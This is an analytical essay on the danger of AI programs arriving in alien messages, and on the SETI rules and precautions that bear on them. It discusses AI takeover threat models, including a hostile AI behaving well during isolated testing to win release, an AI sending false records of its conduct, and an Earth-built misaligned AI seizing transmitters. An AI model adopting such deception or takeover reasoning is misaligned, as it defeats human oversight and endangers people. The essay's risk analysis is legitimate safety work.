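If the chance of release is 1% every year, the chance of no release in *n* years is 0.99^*n*, and release is more likely than not after 69 years. At 0.1% a year, this takes 693 years. Any constant chance above zero eventually leads to release, but the chance could also fall over time.

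| Yearly chance of release | Release within 100 years | Release ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | Certain |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3, and so on | 5% | Certain, but it takes about 10^30 years to reach even odds |
| 1% in year 1, then half the previous year's chance | 2% | 2% |

Release is certain in the long run only if the yearly chances add up to infinity (assuming none reaches 100%). In the last row they add up to 2%, so the AI will probably never get out. In the middle row they add up to infinity, but too slowly to matter in practice, since the universe is only about 10^10 years old.

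Hippke and Learned don't say how the chance would change. The people in charge could improve their safeguards with experience, but the AI would also learn about them, and people tend to become careless when nothing goes wrong for a long time, so it would be rash to assume that the chance would fall.

A better reply is that the receivers can end the experiment. If the risk of release is 1% a year, the total risk is 1% if they destroy the computer after one year and 9.6% if they wait ten. But this limits the risk from only one experiment. If 50 equally careful groups each ran the program for a year, the chance that at least one would release it is about 40%. The number of groups that have the program could therefore matter more than how careful any one group is.

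Despite the title of their paper, Hippke and Learned "strongly encourage" people to read the message, because they think the possible benefit is large enough to justify the small risk. They recommend destroying it only for those who refuse to take any risk. This is consistent with their argument, because reading a message can be worthwhile without being perfectly safe. Destroying the recording would also achieve little unless the message had arrived only once and in only one place. If the sender repeats it in a loop, anyone with a good enough telescope can record it again.

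They advise humans to put no code in their own messages and to send only things like text, pictures and music in simple formats. If considerate aliens do the same, a program in a message is some reason for suspicion.

### What the rules require

The International Academy of Astronautics adopted the first version of SETI's Declaration of Principles in 1989 and replaced it in 2010. The SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection* gives the 2010 text. Discoverers must first check the signal with other investigators, and need not disclose this work while it is under way. Once they confirm the signal, they must report it openly to the public, the scientific community and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Their report must include "any detected information content of the signal itself", with no exception for dangerous content, so they would have to publish any program the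 signal contained.

The current version of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* is dated 1 June 2026. Garrett and colleagues, who led the revision, confirm that the Academy's trustees have adopted it. The declaration covers any observable evidence of alien technology and adds protection for researchers. It also requires peer review of the verification report, which must still include any information content the discoverers have found.

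The clause on data handling calls for "safe, reliable, and resilient" practices. It asks researchers to store the data securely in at least two places, in a form that other scientists can use. Garrett's suggestion that this might indirectly reduce the danger looks optimistic, because these practices protect the data from loss, and keeping usable copies in two places is nearly the opposite of containing a dangerous program.

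Another clause calls for "precautionary protocols" to protect the evidence, but doesn't define them. The International Academy of Astronautics plans to add best-practice guidelines and a code of conduct, so it could adopt a rule against running alien programs without revising the declaration again.

The lack of such a rule is weak evidence of what SETI researchers think of the danger, because few people commented on the drafts. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they invited over 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses. About 15% of the SETI committee's members had commented on the previous draft. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) nevertheless said in a press release that the update had involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners.

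The declaration has no legal standing to forbid anything, as Cooper (2026) points out in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*. Garrett and colleagues chose not to have organisations sign it, because they wanted everyone in SETI to share responsibility for it. But Garrett expects that the discoverer will probably be an astronomer who was looking for something else and may not know the rules. Centauri Dreams quotes the physicist Paul Davies, who belonged to the task group set up to advise after a detection, as saying that nothing would stop an astronomer from going straight to the press or a government.

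The declaration is stricter about replies. Under it, nobody should send one until there have been international consultations through the United Nations and similar bodies. This rule would do little to stop a replicating message, because once humans ran the program, the AI would do the transmitting and would have no reason to follow the rule.

### Turchin's precautions

Turchin proposed stricter rules in 2018. He criticised the declaration for telling scientists to spread news of a detection "promptly, openly, and widely". But that phrase comes from the 1989 version, as daviddarling.info's *Declaration of Principles (Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence)* shows. Hippke and Learned also quoted the 1989 version, eight years after the Academy replaced it. The mistake matters little because both later versions still require discoverers to publish the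 content.

Turchin's first proposal is secrecy. Only the discoverers and a small group of trustees would know exactly where the signal came from. They would not publish the full message, share it with other institutions or store it on a computer with an internet connection. He worries that people who knew the position and frequency might be able to download a strong signal with private dishes one to three metres wide.

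This is not a serious concern for a weak signal. A three-metre dish has an area of about 7 square metres, roughly a four-thousandth of Arecibo's effective area. If a signal were just strong enough for Arecibo to receive 100 bits a second, the small dish would need over 10,000 years to collect a gigabyte, even with an equally quiet receiver. Hiding the position would therefore mainly keep the message from governments and institutions with large telescopes.

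But confirming the signal requires a second observatory, whose staff must be told where to point their telescope. Telling more people makes a leak more likely. Garrett told Cooper that news of the first detection of gravitational waves got out before publication. So did news of BLC-1, a candidate SETI signal that turned out to be human interference. If 20 people know a secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, there is an 87% chance that it will get out within ten years. Turchin recognises that even a leak about the signal's existence would be dangerous, and compares this to the atomic bomb, whose biggest secret was that it was possible.

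Secrecy can also make rivalry worse, because outsiders can't check what the discoverers are doing with the program. If the discoverers publish everything, other teams can look for mistakes in the decoding, expose a hoax or find something dangerous that the first team missed. But publishing would also let more people run the program.

Barnett favours a compromise in which a committee reviews the message before anyone releases it. Worried members could seal it for a few decades and then debate the question again. This makes sense because publication can't be undone. But sealing the message would work only while few others could receive the signal, and independent scientists would need the signal's position to check the discovery. A committee might delay publication long enough for people to think, but it probably couldn't keep a repeating message secret for decades.

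Turchin also proposes that nobody should run a program from a message or build anything it describes. This is the best of his rules, because it forbids the step that the attack depends on, and people would lose nothing by following it if the message is just an encyclopedia. He would also forbid people to follow any instructions in a message. That is too broad, because read literally it would stop them from using the message's lessons to decode it. A narrower rule could let people unpack the data with software written by humans, but forbid them to run the program that came out. One group could still break the rule in private, so it would work best if few people had the program.

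Turchin suggests using a satellite to jam any message that people decide is dangerous. By a rough calculation, a one-kilowatt transmitter in geostationary orbit would be powerful enough. At Arecibo, its signal would be over a thousand times stronger than a message on the same frequencies that was just strong enough to be received at 100 bits a second, even when the telescope was pointing away from the satellite. But a telescope on the far side of the Moon could still pick up the message, and so could any country that disabled the satellite. Jamming would also conflict with the current declaration, under which scientists should seek international protection for the message's frequencies.

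He would also ban people from downloading the message again or owning equipment that could receive it. If small dishes were enough, the ban could apply to some satellite television equipment. If the signal were weaker, the ban would mainly affect large radio telescopes, so it would be easier to enforce but would stop a lot of ordinary astronomy.

Turchin thinks the best precaution is to postpone SETI until humanity has its own superintelligent AI, or at least understands AI better. Reaching that point would end our vulnerable period, which he thinks will happen within a few decades. But he admits that our AI might lose to one with millions of years of machine evolution behind it, and our AI might itself be dangerous.

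Panov told Turchin that postponing SETI would not work, and that a united international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin agrees that SETI is unlikely to be postponed, partly because it has many enthusiasts and independent groups. Even METI continues, although more people agree that it could be dangerous. If Garrett is right about who will make the discovery, most of the risk would remain during a pause in SETI, because astronomers would still be recording the sky for other reasons.

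A delay in running the program is easier to justify than a delay in searching. Receivers with a complete recording lose nothing if the signal stops. Even without one, they probably have time to wait. If they find the signal at a random time during a 10,000-year broadcast, the chance that it will end in the next 30 years is only 0.3%. The main drawback of waiting is that they go without whatever help the program might have given them.

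### The case for running it

Turchin thinks running an AI sent by aliens could sometimes be worth the risk. Altruistic aliens might know that most young civilisations destroy themselves, and send an AI to save them. He imagines that we have only a 1% chance of surviving without help, and that the AI has a 50% chance of saving us and a 50% chance of killing us. Running it would then make us 50 times as likely to survive.

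If those are the only two outcomes, running the program improves our chances whenever

*q* > *s*,

where *q* is the chance that the program saves us and *s* is our chance of surviving without it. The table shows how much our chance of survival would change, in percentage points.

| Chance that the program saves us | Survival without it: 1% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +89 | +40 | 0 |
| 50% | +49 | 0 | −40 |
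| 10% | +9 | −40 | −80 |
| 0.1% | −0.9 | −49.9 | −89.9 |

Running a program with a 50% chance of being friendly makes sense for a civilisation that is almost certain to die otherwise, but it is a terrible risk for one that is probably safe. Turchin made up both of his figures as an illustration, and the 50% fits badly with his view that natural selection favours hostile messages. If only one message in 1,000 were friendly, even a civilisation with a 1% chance of surviving without the program should leave it alone.

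The program might also do nothing. Suppose it has a 5% chance of saving us, a 5% chance of killing us and a 90% chance of not working. If our chance of survival without it is 1%, running it raises that chance to 5.9%. If our chance without it is 90%, running it lowers that chance to 86%. The choice depends on whether our chance without the program is below or above the chance that the program is friendly if it works, which is 50% here, as in Turchin's example.

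The receivers don't have to choose between running the program now and never running it. They could keep it in reserve, and Turchin himself mentions signs of an approaching catastrophe as a reason to run it. If *d* is the chance that they would see the catastrophe coming in time, their chance of survival is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d* × *q*.

Suppose that *d* and *q* are both 50%. If the receivers have a 50% chance of surviving without help, keeping the program in reserve raises that chance to 62.5%. If they start at 90%, it raises their chance to 92.5%. In both cases, waiting is better than running the program immediately. If they start at 1%, waiting gives them a chance of about 26%, so they would do better to run the program at once.

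This calculation assumes that nobody runs the program early. In practice, somebody would have to decide what counted as an emergency, and a frightened government might see one too soon. If there were a 10% chance of a false alarm that led people to run the program when they would otherwise have survived, the civilisation that started at 90% would lose 4.5 points, more than the 2.5 points it had gained by keeping the program.

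### What if the AI is friendly only to its makers?

Christiano gave a different argument for accepting an alien AI, which *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* applies to a civilisation that expects to build a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If the aliens' AI is also misaligned, the receivers are doomed whether or not they accept it. But if it shares the aliens' values, Christiano thinks we should be happy for it to take over the Earth.

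His reason is that we might have been in the aliens' place. He uses the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules before they know what position they will have. A civilisation that did not know whether it would send or receive the message might prefer a rule that let a successful civilisation's AI replace a failed one's. Such a rule would make the universe more likely to contain something somebody had wanted.

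This conclusion differs from Turchin's. He is trying to save humanity, whereas under Christiano's argument the outcome can be a success even if the AI serves only its makers and humans die out. Suppose humans have a 20% chance of building a safe AI, and the alien AI has a 50% chance of serving its makers' values. If a future the aliens wanted is as good as one humans wanted, running the program raises the chance of a good future from 20% to 50%. If the aliens' future is only a tenth as good, the expected value of running the program is 5% of the value of a future humans wanted, compared with 20% for refusing.

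The claim that a bad message would make no difference also requires that we be nearly certain to fail without it. In this example, running a hostile program would eliminate our 20% chance of success. Barnett expects humans to be fairly successful at making AI safe, and so thinks the argument matters little.

Christiano suggested that cooperation with the aliens could also make sense as acausal trade, in which parties that cannot communicate help each other because each predicts that the other will do the same. If our decision to accept friendly alien AIs made other civilisations more likely to accept ours, we might benefit even without receiving anything from this sender. He thought that some argument of this kind was relatively likely to be right.

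Wei Dai was sceptical of Christiano's case. One reason for doubt is that a sender whose program can take over the Earth has no need to offer us a good deal, because it gets what it wants whether or not it would have done anything for us. Being able to reason about such trades doesn't make an AI kind. It would cooperate only if it expected to gain, and a civilisation that would run the program anyway has little to bargain with. The moral argument about the veil of ignorance needs no trade, but it holds only if we care about the aliens' values nearly as much as our own.

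### How could receivers recognise a friendly program?

All these arguments depend on how likely the program is to be friendly, and a hostile sender has reason to make its program look friendly. Suppose one message in ten is friendly. If 99% of friendly messages look friendly but only 10% of hostile ones do, a message that looks friendly has a 52% chance of being friendly. If 90% of hostile messages also look friendly, the chance is only 11%, so the receivers have learned almost nothing from the message's appearance.

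To be convincing, a friendly sender would have to do something that a hostile one could not practically copy. Sharing useful knowledge would not be enough, even if humans could check it without running any alien code, as they could with a mathematical proof or the design of a medicine. A hostile sender could include the same knowledge as bait, and its message would only be slightly longer.

Advice never to run a program from space would be more convincing, because a sender that needed us to run one would defeat its own purpose by giving it. But a message that gave this advice could not also ask us to run a program that would save us. Even if a message gave this advice, we could not be sure that the sender was friendly. Turchin points out that even a warning about dangerous physics experiments might be a lie to keep us from developing a technology.

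Testing the program in isolation has the same weakness. A hostile AI that expected the receivers to release it if it behaved well could be helpful throughout the test. The receivers would know to destroy a program that behaved badly, but they would learn little from good behaviour.

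## Could an AI built on Earth be the sender?

The first sender in a chain could be an AI that humans build. A misaligned superintelligence that had taken over Earth's industry could broadcast a description of itself to civilisations that its ships would not reach for a very long time. James Miller and Alexey Turchin discuss this in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, which they posted on the forum LessWrong on 12 November 2025. They expect such an AI to expand as quickly as possible and think it would use malicious signals because these travel faster than ships.

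### When would it broadcast?

Speed alone is a weak reason. Suppose the AI wants to use the stars of the Andromeda Galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, and its ships travel at 90% of light speed. A successful broadcast would give it a base there about 280,000 years early. But a star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so the AI would gain only about one part in 36,000 of the star's lifetime. The broadcast might also alert the receivers, who could then prepare for the ships. It is worth the risk if

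*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *w*,

where *q* is the chance that the receivers run the program, *g* is the gain from arriving early, and *w* is the chance that receivers who refuse to run it go on to stop ships that would otherwise have succeeded. If *q* is 1%, *w* has to be below about one in 3.6 million.

The AI would have more reason to broadcast if its ships would have failed anyway. A civilisation like ours might build its own superintelligence within decades and be far too strong for ships that arrived 280,000 years later. A message could take it over while it was still weak, turning a future rival into an ally. The AI would also have little to lose by broadcasting to galaxies that its ships can never reach because space is expanding.

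Sending only ships makes more sense if the AI expects to find nobody at its destinations, or if its ships are so fast that the outer shell is thin. If it suspected that older civilisations were nearby, it might do better to stay silent, since sending a hostile program would reveal what the AI was and where to find it. It would probably have to delay its ships too. The AI also couldn't control what receivers did with its code, and they might create a competitor by changing the program's goal before running it. An AI that cared only about what happened on Earth would have no direct use for copies elsewhere.

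### The proposed warning

Miller and Turchin want humans to broadcast a warning, while they still control the transmitters, that humans may soon create a dangerous AI. It would advise listeners never to "execute, compile, or build anything" based on a message from Earth until they have verified that no malicious AI controls the planet. The message would be short, and humans would repeat it in several formats. Miller and Turchin suggest using NASA's Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft, or a dish like Arecibo.

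A warning would most obviously benefit the listeners. A reply under *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* gives an example in which an AI takes over the Earth next year and sends its program to a civilisation in Andromeda. Because of the warning, the civilisation refuses to run the program, so the AI has to send a ship at 90% of light speed. The ship arrives about 280,000 years after the warning, which gives the civilisation time to improve its defences.

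But the warning has a much shorter lead over the AI's program, which also travels at light speed. If the AI seizes control one year after the warning leaves, its program will start to arrive one year after the warning. Humans took a year to decode the single picture in A Sign in Space.

The warning might also end before most receivers start listening. Suppose humans transmit it for one year, the AI then broadcasts for 10,000 years, and each civilisation is vulnerable for 200 years. Only about 2% of the civilisations that could run the AI's program could have heard the warning. Older civilisations could pass it on to younger ones, but the proposal would then depend on their help.

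A warning only about programs from Earth would be easy to evade. The AI could send a ship to a star 100 light-years away and broadcast from there. At 90% of light speed, the trip would take 111 years, so the program would reach Andromeda at most 211 years later than if the AI had broadcast it from Earth. The warning should therefore cover programs from any star, as Turchin's rule for human receivers does.

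### Would it change the AI's behaviour?

Miller and Turchin think the warning might make an AI slightly less likely to attempt a takeover. A failed attempt could lead to the AI's destruction. The faster the AI expects to expand if it succeeds, the more risk it should accept, so anything that slows its expansion makes the attempt less attractive.

The effect would probably be small. Suppose that failure is worth nothing to the AI, and that it would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 50%. If the warning reduced the value of success by 1%, that threshold would rise to about 50.5%. The warning would therefore deter the AI only if its chance of success were between 50% and 50.5%.

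In the warning, humans could also ask listeners to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, and promise to do the same for any AI the listeners created. This is a better argument, because the AI would give up less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output by leaving the Earth its sunlight. If the AI thought there was a one in a million chance of meeting aliens who would reward its kindness with 1% more resources, its expected gain would be one part in 100 million, at least 20 times what it gave up.

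But an AI could work this out without a broadcast. *Message to Any Future AI*, a forum post that collects reasons for an AI to spare humanity, includes a similar bargain among humans, AIs and aliens. It assumes that an AI will read what people have written about it, so publishing the argument online might work nearly as well. A broadcast adds the possibility that real aliens will hear the request. They would still have trouble finding out how the AI had treated anyone, because it could send them false records.

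Miller and Turchin also point out that an AI would have to wait for a signal to travel both ways before it could conclude that nobody was there, which would take 5 million years for Andromeda. The AI might not wait, but keeping some humans alive in the meantime would be a precaution that uses few resources.

### Objections to the warning

One reader asked what Earth could reach in Andromeda with $50 million and present technology. A reply assumed that advanced civilisations would have larger receivers. By the radio figures used earlier, a one-megawatt transmitter on a dish like Arecibo could send a 75-kilobit message to Andromeda by transmitting for a year, if the receiving dish were about 180 kilometres wide and as efficient as Arecibo. A civilisation that could build such a dish might well already have superintelligent AI and so hardly need the warning. Another reader made a similar point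 and was told that humans could ask these civilisations for help.

Present transmitters are strong enough for closer targets. The same equipment could transmit the message in about three weeks to another Arecibo-sized dish 1,000 light-years away. But a ship travelling at 90% of light speed would arrive only 111 years after the warning, and Miller and Turchin think that aliens on nearby stars probably know about us already. They prefer distant targets because aliens there would have more time between the warning and the ship's arrival.

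The chance of reaching anyone at the right moment is also small. If one star in a million produces a civilisation, and Andromeda has a trillion stars, there is about a 4% chance that at least one civilisation there will be in a 200-year vulnerable period when the warning arrives. The beam from an Arecibo-sized dish would cover a patch about 5,000 light-years across, or one nine-hundredth of the galaxy, which reduces the chance to about one in 24,000.

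One reply to this objection is that the potential benefit is enormous and broadcasting is cheap, so sending many warnings may still be worthwhile. That is reasonable only if the warnings are unlikely to do harm. Miller and Turchin admit that a warning could make aliens distrust everything Earth sent afterwards, even if humans had made their AI safe. The damage would be limited if the warning were only about programs, because they could still read our texts and view our pictures.

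Another reader worried that the warning might give aliens the idea of building an AI, and that the aliens would then overtake us. Most civilisations with computers would probably think of the idea themselves, as humans did, but they might take it more seriously after hearing that another planet was close to succeeding.

Miller and Turchin think the fear of revealing our position is misplaced, because the Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. But James Benford argues at Centauri Dreams that neither stray radio transmissions nor deliberate messages have revealed us to anyone. A distant observer might therefore know that the Earth has life but not that it has technology, which a strong warning signal would reveal.

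The most awkward objection is that a warning is harder to explain than a program, because it needs words such as "danger" and "Earth". Miller and Turchin mention CosmicOS as a possible language, but its lessons include programs for the receivers to run. Aliens might therefore have to run code from Earth before they could understand a warning against doing so. A reply under the post recommends starting with pictures, which would avoid the need to run code but might not convey the warning.

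### Sending a language model

Hippke and Learned advise against transmitting code or anything that needs an advanced computer to read. That would rule out the decompression programs that McConnell would include to fit more into the same signal.

Several people have proposed sending an entire AI. GovTech's *Would AI make a good ambassador for Earth in space?* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy raised the idea of using language models to contact aliens "just for fun". Chorost (2024), in *The Visitor from Planet X*, suggests transmitting the code and data of a system like ChatGPT, and notes that the aliens would need computers and would have to recognise the message as a program. *The Greater Goal*, another forum post, proposes sending a collection of AI models with a guide to decoding them.

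Franck Marchis of the SETI Institute and Ignacio López-Francos, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, made a more detailed proposal in the 2024 Scientific American article *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations*. They want to send a language model trained on carefully chosen material, so that aliens could ask it about humanity without waiting years for each answer. Their example is Meta's Llama-3-70B, which takes up about 130 gigabytes. At 100 bits a second, it would take over 300 years to send to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. They propose rounding the model's parameters to shrink it to a few gigabytes, which would cut the time to under 20 years.

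The assumed rounding is too optimistic. Llama-3-70B has 70 billion parameters, so even at one bit per parameter it would fill 8.75 gigabytes and take 22 years to send, and such severe rounding would probably damage the model badly. A model with 8 billion parameters is more realistic. At half a byte per parameter, it would fill 4 gigabytes and take about ten years to send.

*Artificial Ambassadors*, a later post on LessWrong, proposes putting language models on spacecraft, where they could pilot the craft, analyse what it found and talk to any aliens it met. It recommends them partly as a way to store human knowledge, because Chinchilla can compress text to 8.3% of its original size. But that figure excludes the model, which the aliens would need in order to decompress the text. At two bytes for each of its 70 billion parameters, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so it saves space only if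 the archive contains more than about 153 gigabytes of text.

None of these models would be a self-replicating information probe. A language model answers questions when somebody runs it. The proposals do not give it the goal of taking over its hosts or sending itself onward, and a model small enough to transmit in a few decades probably couldn't do either. In the formula for *R*, its chance of causing a rebroadcast is close to zero, unless the aliens like it enough to pass it on.

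Whether an AI built on Earth would become a sender depends on its abilities and instructions, which people could change. A much more capable model that could operate equipment and had orders to spread human culture as widely as possible would have a reason to build transmitters. *Artificial Ambassadors* would already let its model choose a target planet and start the conversation, though the model would have no authority beyond the spacecraft.

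Aliens would find it hard to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one. Hippke and Learned's example of a suspicious message offers a "galactic library" in the form of an AI that learns the receivers' language and answers their questions. Marchis and López-Francos want to send almost exactly this. They acknowledge that unfriendly aliens could misuse the information, but the more obvious problem is that sensible aliens might refuse to run the AI. Sending it would also contradict Miller and Turchin's warning, if humans had sent that too, because the warning asks listeners to reject every program from Earth.

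### What rules apply to outgoing messages?

No binding international rule specifically covers messages to other civilisations. Kovdria (2026) notes in *The 2026 Update of the SETI Declaration from a Legal Standpoint* that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not mention SETI and that SETI's Declaration of Principles is not legally binding. Countries license radio transmitters, but mainly to prevent radio interference.

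The declaration bans replies without international consultation, but only after a confirmed detection. A footnote in the version that the International Academy of Astronautics adopted in June 2026 says the declaration does not address messages sent before then. Humans could therefore transmit a warning or a language model today without breaking the declaration.

Even the rule on replies is incomplete, because the final text leaves the procedure for consultations to a separate agreement. Garrett and colleagues report that the rule's wording was among the last points under discussion, with a stricter version in the 2024 draft than in August 2025. In 1995 an earlier committee drafted principles for sending messages, which the United Nations space committee received in 2000, but *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) notes that these also concentrated on what to do after a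 detection.

In 2020, the lawyer Richard Bilder asked in *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)* whether the world needed a treaty on contact with aliens. Such a treaty would be difficult to enforce. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), which supports sending messages to aliens (METI), argues that nobody can prevent unauthorised transmissions, so any guidelines should be reasonable enough for people to follow voluntarily.

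In practice, the owners of large transmitters have the most control over what is sent. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) describes the Cosmic Call of 1999, a private project that cost about $100,000 and sent a message written by two people. Officials in Kiev halted the transmissions after hearing that the message was dangerous and that American deep-space stations had refused to send it. The Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev went to Kiev to reassure them, and the transmissions resumed on 30 June.

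Garrett has since called for more guidance on signals that contain data or machine-readable content. In the abstract of his October paper, reproduced in Cowing (2026), *Beyond The Beacon*, he warns that large companies now have the computing power, and in some cases the receivers, to pursue an alien signal on their own without disclosing what they find. His paper is about incoming messages, but the Academy could add Hippke and Learned's advice against transmitting code to the same guidelines. This might discourage humans from sending a program, but it would not restrain an AI that had taken over the transmitters.
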